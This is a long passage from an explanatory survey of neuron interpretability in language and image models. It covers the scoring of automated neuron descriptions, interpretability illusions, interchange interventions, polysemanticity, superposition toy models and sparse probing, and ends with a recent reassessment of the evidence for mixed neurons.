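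GPT-4's scores did not help identify the better descriptions, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which may be too narrow a range for a correlation to show. The test is also harsh in that it counts any activation above zero as firing, however weak, whereas GPT-4 based its descriptions on each neuron's strongest activations.

Some of the errors suggest that GPT-4 had found only part of a sensible pattern. One neuron, described as "days of the week," fired on days of the week only when they followed the word "on," and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another, described as detecting small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "major." The researchers inspected 100 descriptions that did not cover some of a neuron's activity. In at least six cases, the neuron fired on the opposite of what the description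 named. More often, the text left out was unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group of its own, as one would expect if a neuron responds to several concepts.

### How a false description can get a high score

Huang and colleagues also explained how such descriptions could have scored above 0.8. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000," and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001." The description is wrong about half of what it names. Of the ten excerpts behind OpenAI's score, the five with the strongest activations all contain "2000," so the error can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random ones. If a share n of all texts contains "2001," the probability of this is

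1 − (1 − n)⁵

If 0.1 percent of excerpts contain "2001," the probability that five random excerpts include one of them is about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the false description can get a perfect score. It would take 693 random excerpts to have an even chance of including one with "2001." The same calculation applies to the scores that Choi and colleagues gave their descriptions of Llama's neurons, because those scores also depend on only five random excerpts per pole.

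Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this weakness in 18 measures of description quality. They illustrated it with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" is too broad but scores as high as "pet" on recall, and "dog" is too narrow but scores as high as "pet" on precision. Only "pet" gets the highest score on IoU, the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*.

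They then ran two checks on real neurons in image and language models. For each neuron, they took the labels marking which inputs contained its best-matching concept, and either deleted half of them at random or added random labels until there were twice as many. Either change should make the match worse, so a good measure should give a lower score. Only five measures passed both checks: F1, IoU, cosine similarity, correlation, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

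The correlation passed only when the inputs were a plain random sample. Adding false labels then lowered it for more than 99 percent of neurons, compared with only about 60 percent when half the sample consisted of the neuron's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's score. Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top images, as Bau and colleagues did, in effect measures recall, which adding false labels never lowered. The approval rates in *Network Dissection* therefore could not be used to detect labels that were too broad.

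The drawback of a plain random sample is that it has to be large, since most neurons fire rarely.

### Different texts suggest different meanings

The description of a neuron can also depend on which texts a researcher searches for its strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of several units in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

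Each of the three sets of sentences would have supported a confident description, and the other two would have contradicted it. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four sources.

They call this an interpretability illusion and give three causes. Sentences from the four sources fall in separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences differ from source to source. Nearby sentences in this space tend to be similar, so the top ten often share a topic whether or not the unit represents it. Finally, people are good at seeing patterns, and some annotators found far more than others.

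The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, about as often as for single units. A shared topic among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents that topic. This result may not apply to the neurons inside an MLP block, however, because the units tested were coordinates of the vector that leaves BERT's last layer, and there is less reason to expect those coordinates to be special.

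Some of the patterns were real. The researchers checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of units and words within a single source of text, and of 1.9 percent in all four sources at once, which is still far more than expected by chance. They advised testing a description on several kinds of text.

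Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, goes further and makes the choice of text part of the measurement. Wilam's method asks which neurons respond to a given element of the Python programming language, such as a "for" loop. A program generates prompts that contain the element, drawing the variable names, length and surrounding code at the rates found in a large collection of Python files. A second set of prompts has the same word in another role, for instance inside a comment. For each neuron, the method computes

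z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the activation and μ and σ are the neuron's average and spread on ordinary code. The result is the average z on the first set minus the average z on the second. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop, over and above the word "for," by twice its ordinary spread.

Wilam generates all the prompts twice, with different surrounding code, to measure how much the results vary by chance. In the language model OpenCoder-1.5B, changing the proportions of each kind of prompt typically shifted the results 2.34 times as much as regenerating them did. So even for something as well defined as a programming construct, the results depend on the mix of prompts.

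### Information that the model holds but does not use

A trained classifier can easily find a concept almost anywhere in a network. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the concept in a description from the activations of 16 neurons with similar descriptions. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for classifiers that used 16 random neurons. The random neurons evidently carried much of the same information, but the model did not necessarily rely on them for it.

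Researchers say information is encoded if someone can recover it from a model's activations, and used if the model's output depends on it. Engine noise, for example, encodes a car's speed, but turning up the noise doesn't make the car go faster.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured the difference in a multilingual version of BERT. Their units were again the coordinates of a layer's output vector, which has 768 of them. They used three methods to rank the units by how much each mattered to a grammatical property such as tense. Two relied on a trained classifier, called a probe. The third compared each unit's average value for different forms, such as past and present.

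The researchers tested whether the top neurons in each ranking encoded a property by giving classifiers only those neurons and measuring how well the classifiers identified it. To test whether the model used that information, they shifted the neurons' activations from their average for one form toward their average for another and let the model continue. A successful shift turned "makes" into "made," changing the tense but not the verb.

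The two tests favored different rankings. One of the probe methods usually gave the best classification with few units, but the method without a probe was usually best at changing the model's output. In the last layer, shifting 80 units chosen by the method without a probe switched Spanish words between singular and plural in 40 percent of predictions. Using that probe method's ranking, the figure was 16 percent with 140 units. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

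The kind of intervention matters too. Shifting the 50 top units for Spanish gender in an early layer changed 37 percent of the predictions to the same word in another gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero (ablation) changed none of them in this way, and only 1 percent of the predictions were wrong. From ablation alone, these units would have seemed unnecessary for gender.

### Swapping activations between inputs

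To test whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons as their descriptions suggest, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention. It takes a neuron's activation from one input and inserts it while the model processes another:

1. Run the model on a source input s and record the neuron's activation, a(s).
2. Run it on a base input b, but replace the neuron's activation with a(s).
3. Check whether the output is now the one that belongs to the source.

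With M for the model's output and an arrow for the replacement, the neuron passes if

M(b, with a ← a(s)) = M(s)

They illustrate this with the prompt "The year after Y is." Suppose a neuron's description is "years," and Y is 2023 in the base prompt and 2000 in the source prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the swap should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects the answer.

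They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, that covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. They designed two tasks for each concept, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometers, and ran 256 pairs of inputs per task. They swapped whole groups of neurons, chosen by the description and its score, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the relevant words in the test inputs.

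On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. The exception was numbers, where it worked better. Choosing neurons by their activations worked far better on every task. In the first layer, swapping the top 20 percent of neurons by this method had 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

This comparison is stronger evidence against GPT-4's descriptions than against neurons. The model did have neurons that mattered for each task, but the descriptions failed to identify them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the winning method had access to the test inputs, while the descriptions were based on other text. Still, people want descriptions so that they can find the right neurons without running a new experiment for each task.

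Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the expected effect. In the middle and later layers, they had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers at once. They take this as a sign that single neurons are not the best units to study.

But a neuron can fail this test even when its description is perfect. In the XOR network from earlier, neuron B's description is "1 if both are on, otherwise 0," and the output is A − 2B. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping B alone gives 1 − 2 = −1, but the source's output is 0. Swapping A and B together gives the correct answer. B's description is accurate and the network uses B, but the output also depends on A. The failure of single swaps in GPT-2 XL therefore shows that no neuron the researchers tried carried a whole concept alone. It doesn't show whether many neurons each made a contribution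 that someone could describe.

Researchers also disagree about a related method that searches for a direction in the activations and swaps only the part of the activations along that direction. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this method could also create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations.

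### Descriptions that are too vague to test

Some descriptions are so vague that they are hard to judge right or wrong. One written by GPT-4 reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods," which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Another mentions "pizza and related food items," which could mean pizza toppings, Italian food or both. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in OpenAI's catalog contain the phrase "related to," and readers can't ask what was meant, as they could in conversation.

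Huang and colleagues considered a restricted form of English with fewer ambiguities. But readers would need training to interpret it, so they suggested that a formal language with exact rules, such as a programming language, might be better.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, built a language of this kind. Its basic terms match an exact string, all forms of a word, or any member of a category. Descriptions can join these terms in sequence, list them as alternatives, or restrict them to a context. For example, a description of color words in the context of politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple." They tested the language on learned features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B rather than on neurons, and found its descriptions about as accurate as English ones.

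The formal descriptions were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that use English. They were also more consistent: when the describing model saw different samples of text for the same feature, it produced identical formal descriptions 34 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent and 0 percent for the two English methods. In a study, 24 AI experts used the descriptions to write phrases that would activate each feature and a similar phrase that would not. They did as well or better with the formal description for 9 of 12 features.

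Formal rules still leave some ambiguity, because a category needs a name. One description used the category "musician" for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, which wrongly suggests that the feature would also fire on "guitarist." Another correctly named the days of the week, but people responded with single words such as "Monday," whereas the feature fired strongly only on days in full sentences. Features that mix many concepts still got long, incoherent lists.

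### Are newer descriptions better?

Newer descriptions are much better at predicting when a neuron fires, but they are still weak at describing how it affects the output. The most direct evidence comes from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues and several alternatives.

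In their input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to its description and five that should not. A description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. Choi and colleagues' descriptions passed for 90 percent of neurons, and those from a simpler method that also used the strongest activations passed for 86 percent. These results are encouraging, but the test is much easier than the 2023 test. A description unrelated to the neuron would pass about half the time, and one that covered only one of a neuron's several meanings could pass easily.

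For the output test, the researchers had the model write text while they held the neuron's activation at a high value, then did the same with two random neurons. Another language model had to pick which text matched the description, so guessing would be right one time in three. Both kinds of description did worse on this test than descriptions based on the words a neuron makes more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a feature fires on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Someone needs both facts to see that it helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war."

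Combining the two kinds of information usually gave the best results. Other researchers have also begun to treat them separately. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it promotes or suppresses. *FADE* (2025) scores a description on four measures, one of which concerns the causal effect on the model's output, and reports that a single measure, such as simulation, is often misleading. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a neuron for "blue" to fire on that word, stay near zero otherwise, and shift the output toward or away from blue-related concepts when someone changes its activation.

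Better methods for writing descriptions have not removed the older problems with scoring them. *NeuronScope*, the multi-agent system, reached average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 in selected layers of three models, and revising the descriptions raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10. But the researchers chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, tested the descriptions on text that strongly activated those neurons, and did not test the neurons' effect on the model's output.

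In their worked example, the first agent reported that a neuron in Llama's fifth layer fired strongly on words such as "calculate" and "compute," but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. One of them refers to odd uses of double braces. The system uses double braces to highlight active tokens, so that description may be about the highlighting rather than the text.

Similar mistakes occur with learned features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18 to 32 percent of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish between senses of the same word. The paper describes one feature whose automatic label reflected surface patterns in the text rather than the feature's function.

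In 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire got a more favorable result on causal effects than the 2023 swaps did, at least on text where the neurons fired strongly. Their test allows for each neuron contributing only partially, whereas the single-neuron swaps required one neuron to carry a whole concept.

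## Why would one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

Many of the errors Huang and colleagues found in GPT-4's descriptions suggested that a neuron had a second meaning. If many neurons have several meanings, no method can give each one a short, accurate label. Researchers had reasons to expect such neurons long before anyone tried to label the neurons of a language model.

### Distributed representation

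In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists built models of thought from networks of simple units. The most obvious way for such a network to represent a set of things is to have one unit for each. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). They wrote that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of its knowledge. For that reason, many people had assumed it was the best way to use a network.

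The alternative is a distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern of activity across many units. Touretzky and Hinton built a working rule-following program in which "each unit contributes to the representation of many symbols." They conceded that symbols are harder to manipulate this way than when each has its own unit.

Distributed representations can represent more things with the same number of units. Ten on/off units can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each has its own pattern of on and off units. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe one neuron per thing as inefficient for this reason. But patterns can be ambiguous when several things are present at once. If one thing turns on units 1 and 2 and another turns on units 3 and 4, together they turn on all four units, as would a third thing on units 1 and 3 together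 with a fourth on units 2 and 4.

Training does not directly determine which kind of representation a network ends up with. Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that the training examples specify inputs and outputs but no values for the hidden units in between. Researchers can find out what those units represent only by examining the trained network.

### Cats and cars in one neuron

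Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in the image network InceptionV1. They believed that the typical neuron was understandable or, if it wasn't, that some other direction in the layer was. One of their best examples was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. As they rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the real ones.

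Other neurons were polysemantic. The neuron labeled 4e:55 fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these have something subtle in common by using feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron fire more strongly. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron responded to each of these separately.

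Olah and colleagues also found that the network mixes concepts it has already separated. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the information about cars is spread across several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this frees neurons for more important work. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. They called this phenomenon superposition.

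### A median score of zero

The examples in *Zoom In* were a few neurons that the researchers had picked out. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated a sample of neurons from a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. For comparison, they also rated features learned by a sparse autoencoder trained on the neurons' activations.

The annotator did not know which units were neurons. To avoid judging units by their strongest activations alone, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals, from zero to the maximum, and drew text from all of them. The annotator then tried to interpret the unit and gave up to 14 points:

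- 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- 5 for how well the tokens with high activations fit it
- 3 for how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it
- 3 for how specific it was

The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and learned features. The median score was 12 for learned features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text.

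The difference is too large to be explained by chance in sampling, but the only annotator co-wrote the paper. The model also had only 512 neurons to handle every kind of text in its training data, so it may have had to mix concepts more than a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons would. Shone and Dunlap, among others, have since questioned how much this kind of evidence counts against neurons as units of explanation.

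Bricken and colleagues also found concepts that were very hard to detect by looking at individual neurons. For example, one learned feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. But when they searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found Arabic script only once. The feature's direction had substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations tracked it most closely responded to many non-English languages.

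Neel Nanda, who trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model, reported a similar pattern in a comment published with the paper. He could explain about 4 percent of the learned features well with a single neuron each, and another 4 percent with two to ten neurons each. The remaining 92 percent were spread over many neurons. A statistical test showed that the neuron axes were still special compared with other directions.

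### A toy model of superposition

Olah and colleagues had guessed why a network might mix concepts. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in a model small enough to analyze mathematically. Its input is a list of n concepts (they call them features), each with a strength between 0 and 1. The model has to compress the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover it:

h = Wx
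x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of strengths, h is the compressed vector and x′ is the model's reconstruction. Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the model stores one concept. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of those directions, and b is a bias. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. In the training data, each concept is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength. Elhage and colleagues made the concepts sparse (usually absent) because this seems true of the world. Most tokens in a text, for example, do not refer to Martin Luther King.

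In one experiment, the model had two dimensions for five concepts of different importance. When every concept was always present, the model stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more concepts than it had dimensions, however rare the concepts were.

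### Three concepts in two dimensions

A smaller case shows why the ReLU and the rarity of the concepts both matter. Suppose the model has to store three equally important concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best way to share the space is to arrange them in an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−1/2, √3/2)
C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To store several concepts at once, the model adds their vectors. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction, then applies the ReLU. With the bias at zero, this gives:

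| Present | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−1/2, √3/2) | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the other two get readings of −1/2. These false signals are called interference, and they arise because the directions are not at right angles. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the result is exactly right. When two concepts are present, each reduces the other's reading, and the model recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out.

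Without the ReLU, sharing would not be worthwhile. The loss then has roughly the form

Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of concept i. The first sum is the cost of leaving concepts out, and the second is the cost of interference. In the triangle, nothing is left out, but there are six interference terms of 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5. Storing A and B at right angles and dropping C costs only 1. With the ReLU, and one concept present at a time, the triangle costs nothing.

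Rarity matters because the errors occur only when concepts coincide. Suppose each concept is independently present with probability p, always at strength 1. The expected squared error of the triangle is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to store two concepts perfectly and always guess p for the third. This has an expected error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is 1/3. If each concept is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the alternative. If each is present 1 percent of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, or 65 times as large.

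In two dimensions the savings are small, but they grow quickly with the number of dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Two such directions interfere only slightly, and a small negative bias before the ReLU can remove that interference. A language model also has many rare concepts to store. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of their own team, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

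### When the dimensions are neurons

The triangle can be turned by any angle without changing the readings or the loss, so nothing makes its two axes special, and they are not neurons. If the axes were neurons in the positions above, the first would output 1 for A and −1/2 for both B and C, so a negative output could mean either B or C. Turning the triangle would change which concepts gave outputs of the same sign.

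Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer to see whether concepts line up with neurons when the axes are special. Their model had ten concepts and five neurons. When concepts were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single concept and the model dropped the other five. When concepts were present between about 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important kept their own neurons and the next three shared two neurons. Below about 4 percent, every concept corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each concept has a different pair, each neuron helps represent four concepts.

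This model's task did not require the extra ReLU, and when it could, the model learned weights that made the ReLU irrelevant. So Elhage and colleagues also trained models to compute the absolute value of each input, which does require a ReLU. Two neurons are enough for one input, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). A model with 40 neurons could handle 20 inputs without sharing neurons, but they gave it 100 inputs. As the inputs became rarer, the neurons went from each responding to one input to each responding to many.

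In between, the same model contained both kinds of neurons, and those that responded to a single input tended to represent the most important inputs. Many of the others had a large weight for one input and smaller weights for several more. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main input, while its weak activations would come from a mix of inputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this resembles what researchers had seen in language models.

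They also cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalize from toy models to real ones. Even toy models differ from one another. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) compares the model by Elhage and colleagues with one that adds up the outputs of its nonlinear layer before computing the loss. With six concepts in three dimensions, the first model sometimes makes a concept share space even when that concept is orders of magnitude more important than any other, but the second does not. So it would be risky to use a toy model to predict which concepts will get their own neurons in a real network.

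### Polysemanticity, distribution and superposition

People often confuse polysemanticity, distribution and superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A concept is distributed if the network represents it with several neurons. A whole layer is in superposition if it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a researcher can demonstrate polysemanticity by studying one neuron and distribution by studying one concept. Demonstrating superposition requires finding more concepts than neurons.

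The three can occur in different combinations:

| Example | One neuron, several concepts | One concept, several neurons | More concepts than neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six neurons compute the absolute values of three inputs | No | Yes | No |
| One neuron fires on A or B and nothing distinguishes the two | Yes | No | No |
| Two neurons store A as (1, 1) and B as (1, −1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 neurons each respond to one Python concept and one romance-novel concept | Yes | No | Yes |
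| Two neurons store three concepts in a triangle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row comes from Bricken and colleagues, who had tried to prevent polysemanticity by preventing superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they imagined a model with a single on/off neuron and text that contains one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D. Each concept is always followed by a different token.

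If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and has to choose among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

(3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favors the mixed neuron. The model has in effect merged A and B into one category, and nothing later in the model could separate them, so this isn't superposition.

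The fourth row is an example from Gurnee and colleagues. Each neuron has one meaning in Python code and another in romance novels, and a text is almost never both. If an earlier layer has already detected which kind of text it is, later layers can use that information to interpret the neurons. The layer represents 200 concepts with 100 neurons, even though each concept uses only one neuron.

If a layer of neurons represents more concepts than it has neurons, some of those neurons must respond to more than one concept. But superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that such neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparse activity.

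Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues contrast a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery, with one that fires on dice and poetry. They admit that the distinction is subjective. In the XOR network from earlier, neuron A fires when either input is on. It seems to have two meanings if you consider the inputs separately, but only one if you count how many are on.

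### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues looked for these phenomena in seven real language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 concepts in ten categories, such as the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. They used sparse probing. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer to detect a concept, but a sparse probe can use only k of them. The researchers varied k from 256 down to 1. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the concept, whereas a concept that takes several neurons to detect may be distributed across them.

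Their clearest evidence of mixing came from 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors," whose words mean something different apart. The probes had to distinguish each term from phrases containing only one of its words. For every term, many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text, those neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and many other phrases. When the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe." A description based on those examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responded to.

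None of these neurons was specific to "social security," but the sum of three neurons in the same layer was. In an idealized version, each of the three outputs 1 for "social security" and for a hundred other phrases, but no two of them share any other phrase. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. The real neurons sometimes fired more strongly on other phrases than on "social security," but their sum still separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

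Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at a given token. This is like the case in the triangle where only one concept is present at a time and the readings are exact.

The three neurons show both polysemanticity and distribution, but the evidence for superposition is less direct because nobody counted the concepts. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there must be more concepts than neurons, because GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as their idealized model of superposition predicts.

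The best 50 neurons for each compound term detected it better than the best 50 from a set of random directions. This would be surprising if the neuron axes were irrelevant and the model stored the terms in arbitrary directions. It suggests that sharing happens among small groups of neurons.

The same study found neurons that seemed to have just one meaning. They were mostly in the middle layers and responded to the context of a text, such as French, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which also use it.

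Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text in that context and hardly affected its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, zeroing one neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. So a neuron can respond only to French and still account for very little of what the model does with French.

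Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these neurons had only one meaning. Proof would require an exact definition of French and a search of billions of tokens for rare exceptions. The French neuron also fired on French names in English text, and many code neurons did not fire on comments. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

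A concept can also need several neurons without being in superposition. Some neurons responded to a particular sport and the athletes who play it, so a probe for "athlete" would need several of them, even though each has a clear meaning. A model could also represent living female soccer players with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Gurnee and colleagues could recognize the first case by checking whether the neurons fired on different people, but they had no equally simple test for the second.

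### What mixing does to an explanation

Polysemanticity on its own makes a neuron's description longer. If a neuron fires on cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, a description that lists all three can still predict its activations and pass the replacement test. But the list may miss rare items, and polysemanticity also makes the connections between neurons harder to explain. As Olah and colleagues pointed out, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

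Distribution causes a different problem, because every neuron's description can be correct while none mentions the concept. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "social security" might find three neurons that list it among hundreds of other phrases, or none if the lists were incomplete. Ablating any one of the three might change little. The information that identifies the phrase is in their sum, so the explanation needs a rule for combining the neurons as well as a description of each. When each neuron responds to one kind of thing, as with the ones for different sports, the rule can simply be to group them under a heading.

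If the concepts are distributed but don't outnumber the neurons, a researcher can in principle choose new axes that give each concept its own. In the table's third row, turning the axes by 45 degrees is enough. Superposition makes this impossible because there are more concepts than axes. The researcher has to look for more directions than there are neurons, without knowing how many to expect. Elhage and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to ruling out harmful behavior, which seems to require a complete list of the model's concepts.

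Even a complete list would not make each reading reliable by itself. In the triangle, a reading of 1/2 for A could mean that A is present at half strength or that A and B are both present at full strength. A person would have to check the reading for B to know which.

Describing the neurons themselves avoids that search, since their number is known and the replacement test requires only correct predictions of their activations. But a correct description of a heavily mixed neuron might have to list how strongly it fires on hundreds of unrelated phrases. A person who read it would still need to look at the other neurons that fire on a given phrase to know what this one contributes there.

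## Was the evidence for mixed neurons misread?

Nick Cammarata helped produce some of the best-known evidence that neurons are hard to explain. He worked on *Zoom In*, which presented the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and later started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he wrote that he and much of the field had misread this evidence. In his essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that a network's own neurons are its understandable building blocks. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training a second model to untangle them.

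A month later, Shone and Dunlap defended neurons on different grounds, by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

### Cars in the dog neurons

The example that introduced superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 that spreads information about cars over several dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata found the circuit in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the information there so that later layers could recover it.

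Storing something this way is useful only if a later neuron recovers it. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of three dog neurons, d₁, d₂ and d₃, while a dog activates at most two of them, also at strength 1. A later neuron could detect the car by computing

car = relu(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 2)

which is 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. According to Cammarata, nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination. He now attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no one who has published one.

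This removes the most famous example of superposition, but it is weaker evidence about other networks, where few people have looked for such circuits. The 2023 sparse-probing study found that three neurons in a language model identify "social security" when their activations are added together. A similar question remains open there, because the researchers did the adding themselves and we don't know whether a later layer does the same.

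Cammarata now also thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Mu and Andreas similarly noticed that cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails. But the cat and car neuron also fires on cat legs, and the images that Olah and colleagues generated to activate it contained whiskers and shiny car fronts. The V-shape explanation would have to account for these too. One way to test it would be to show the network V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

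### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Researchers who first studied the last layer of InceptionV1 could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable.

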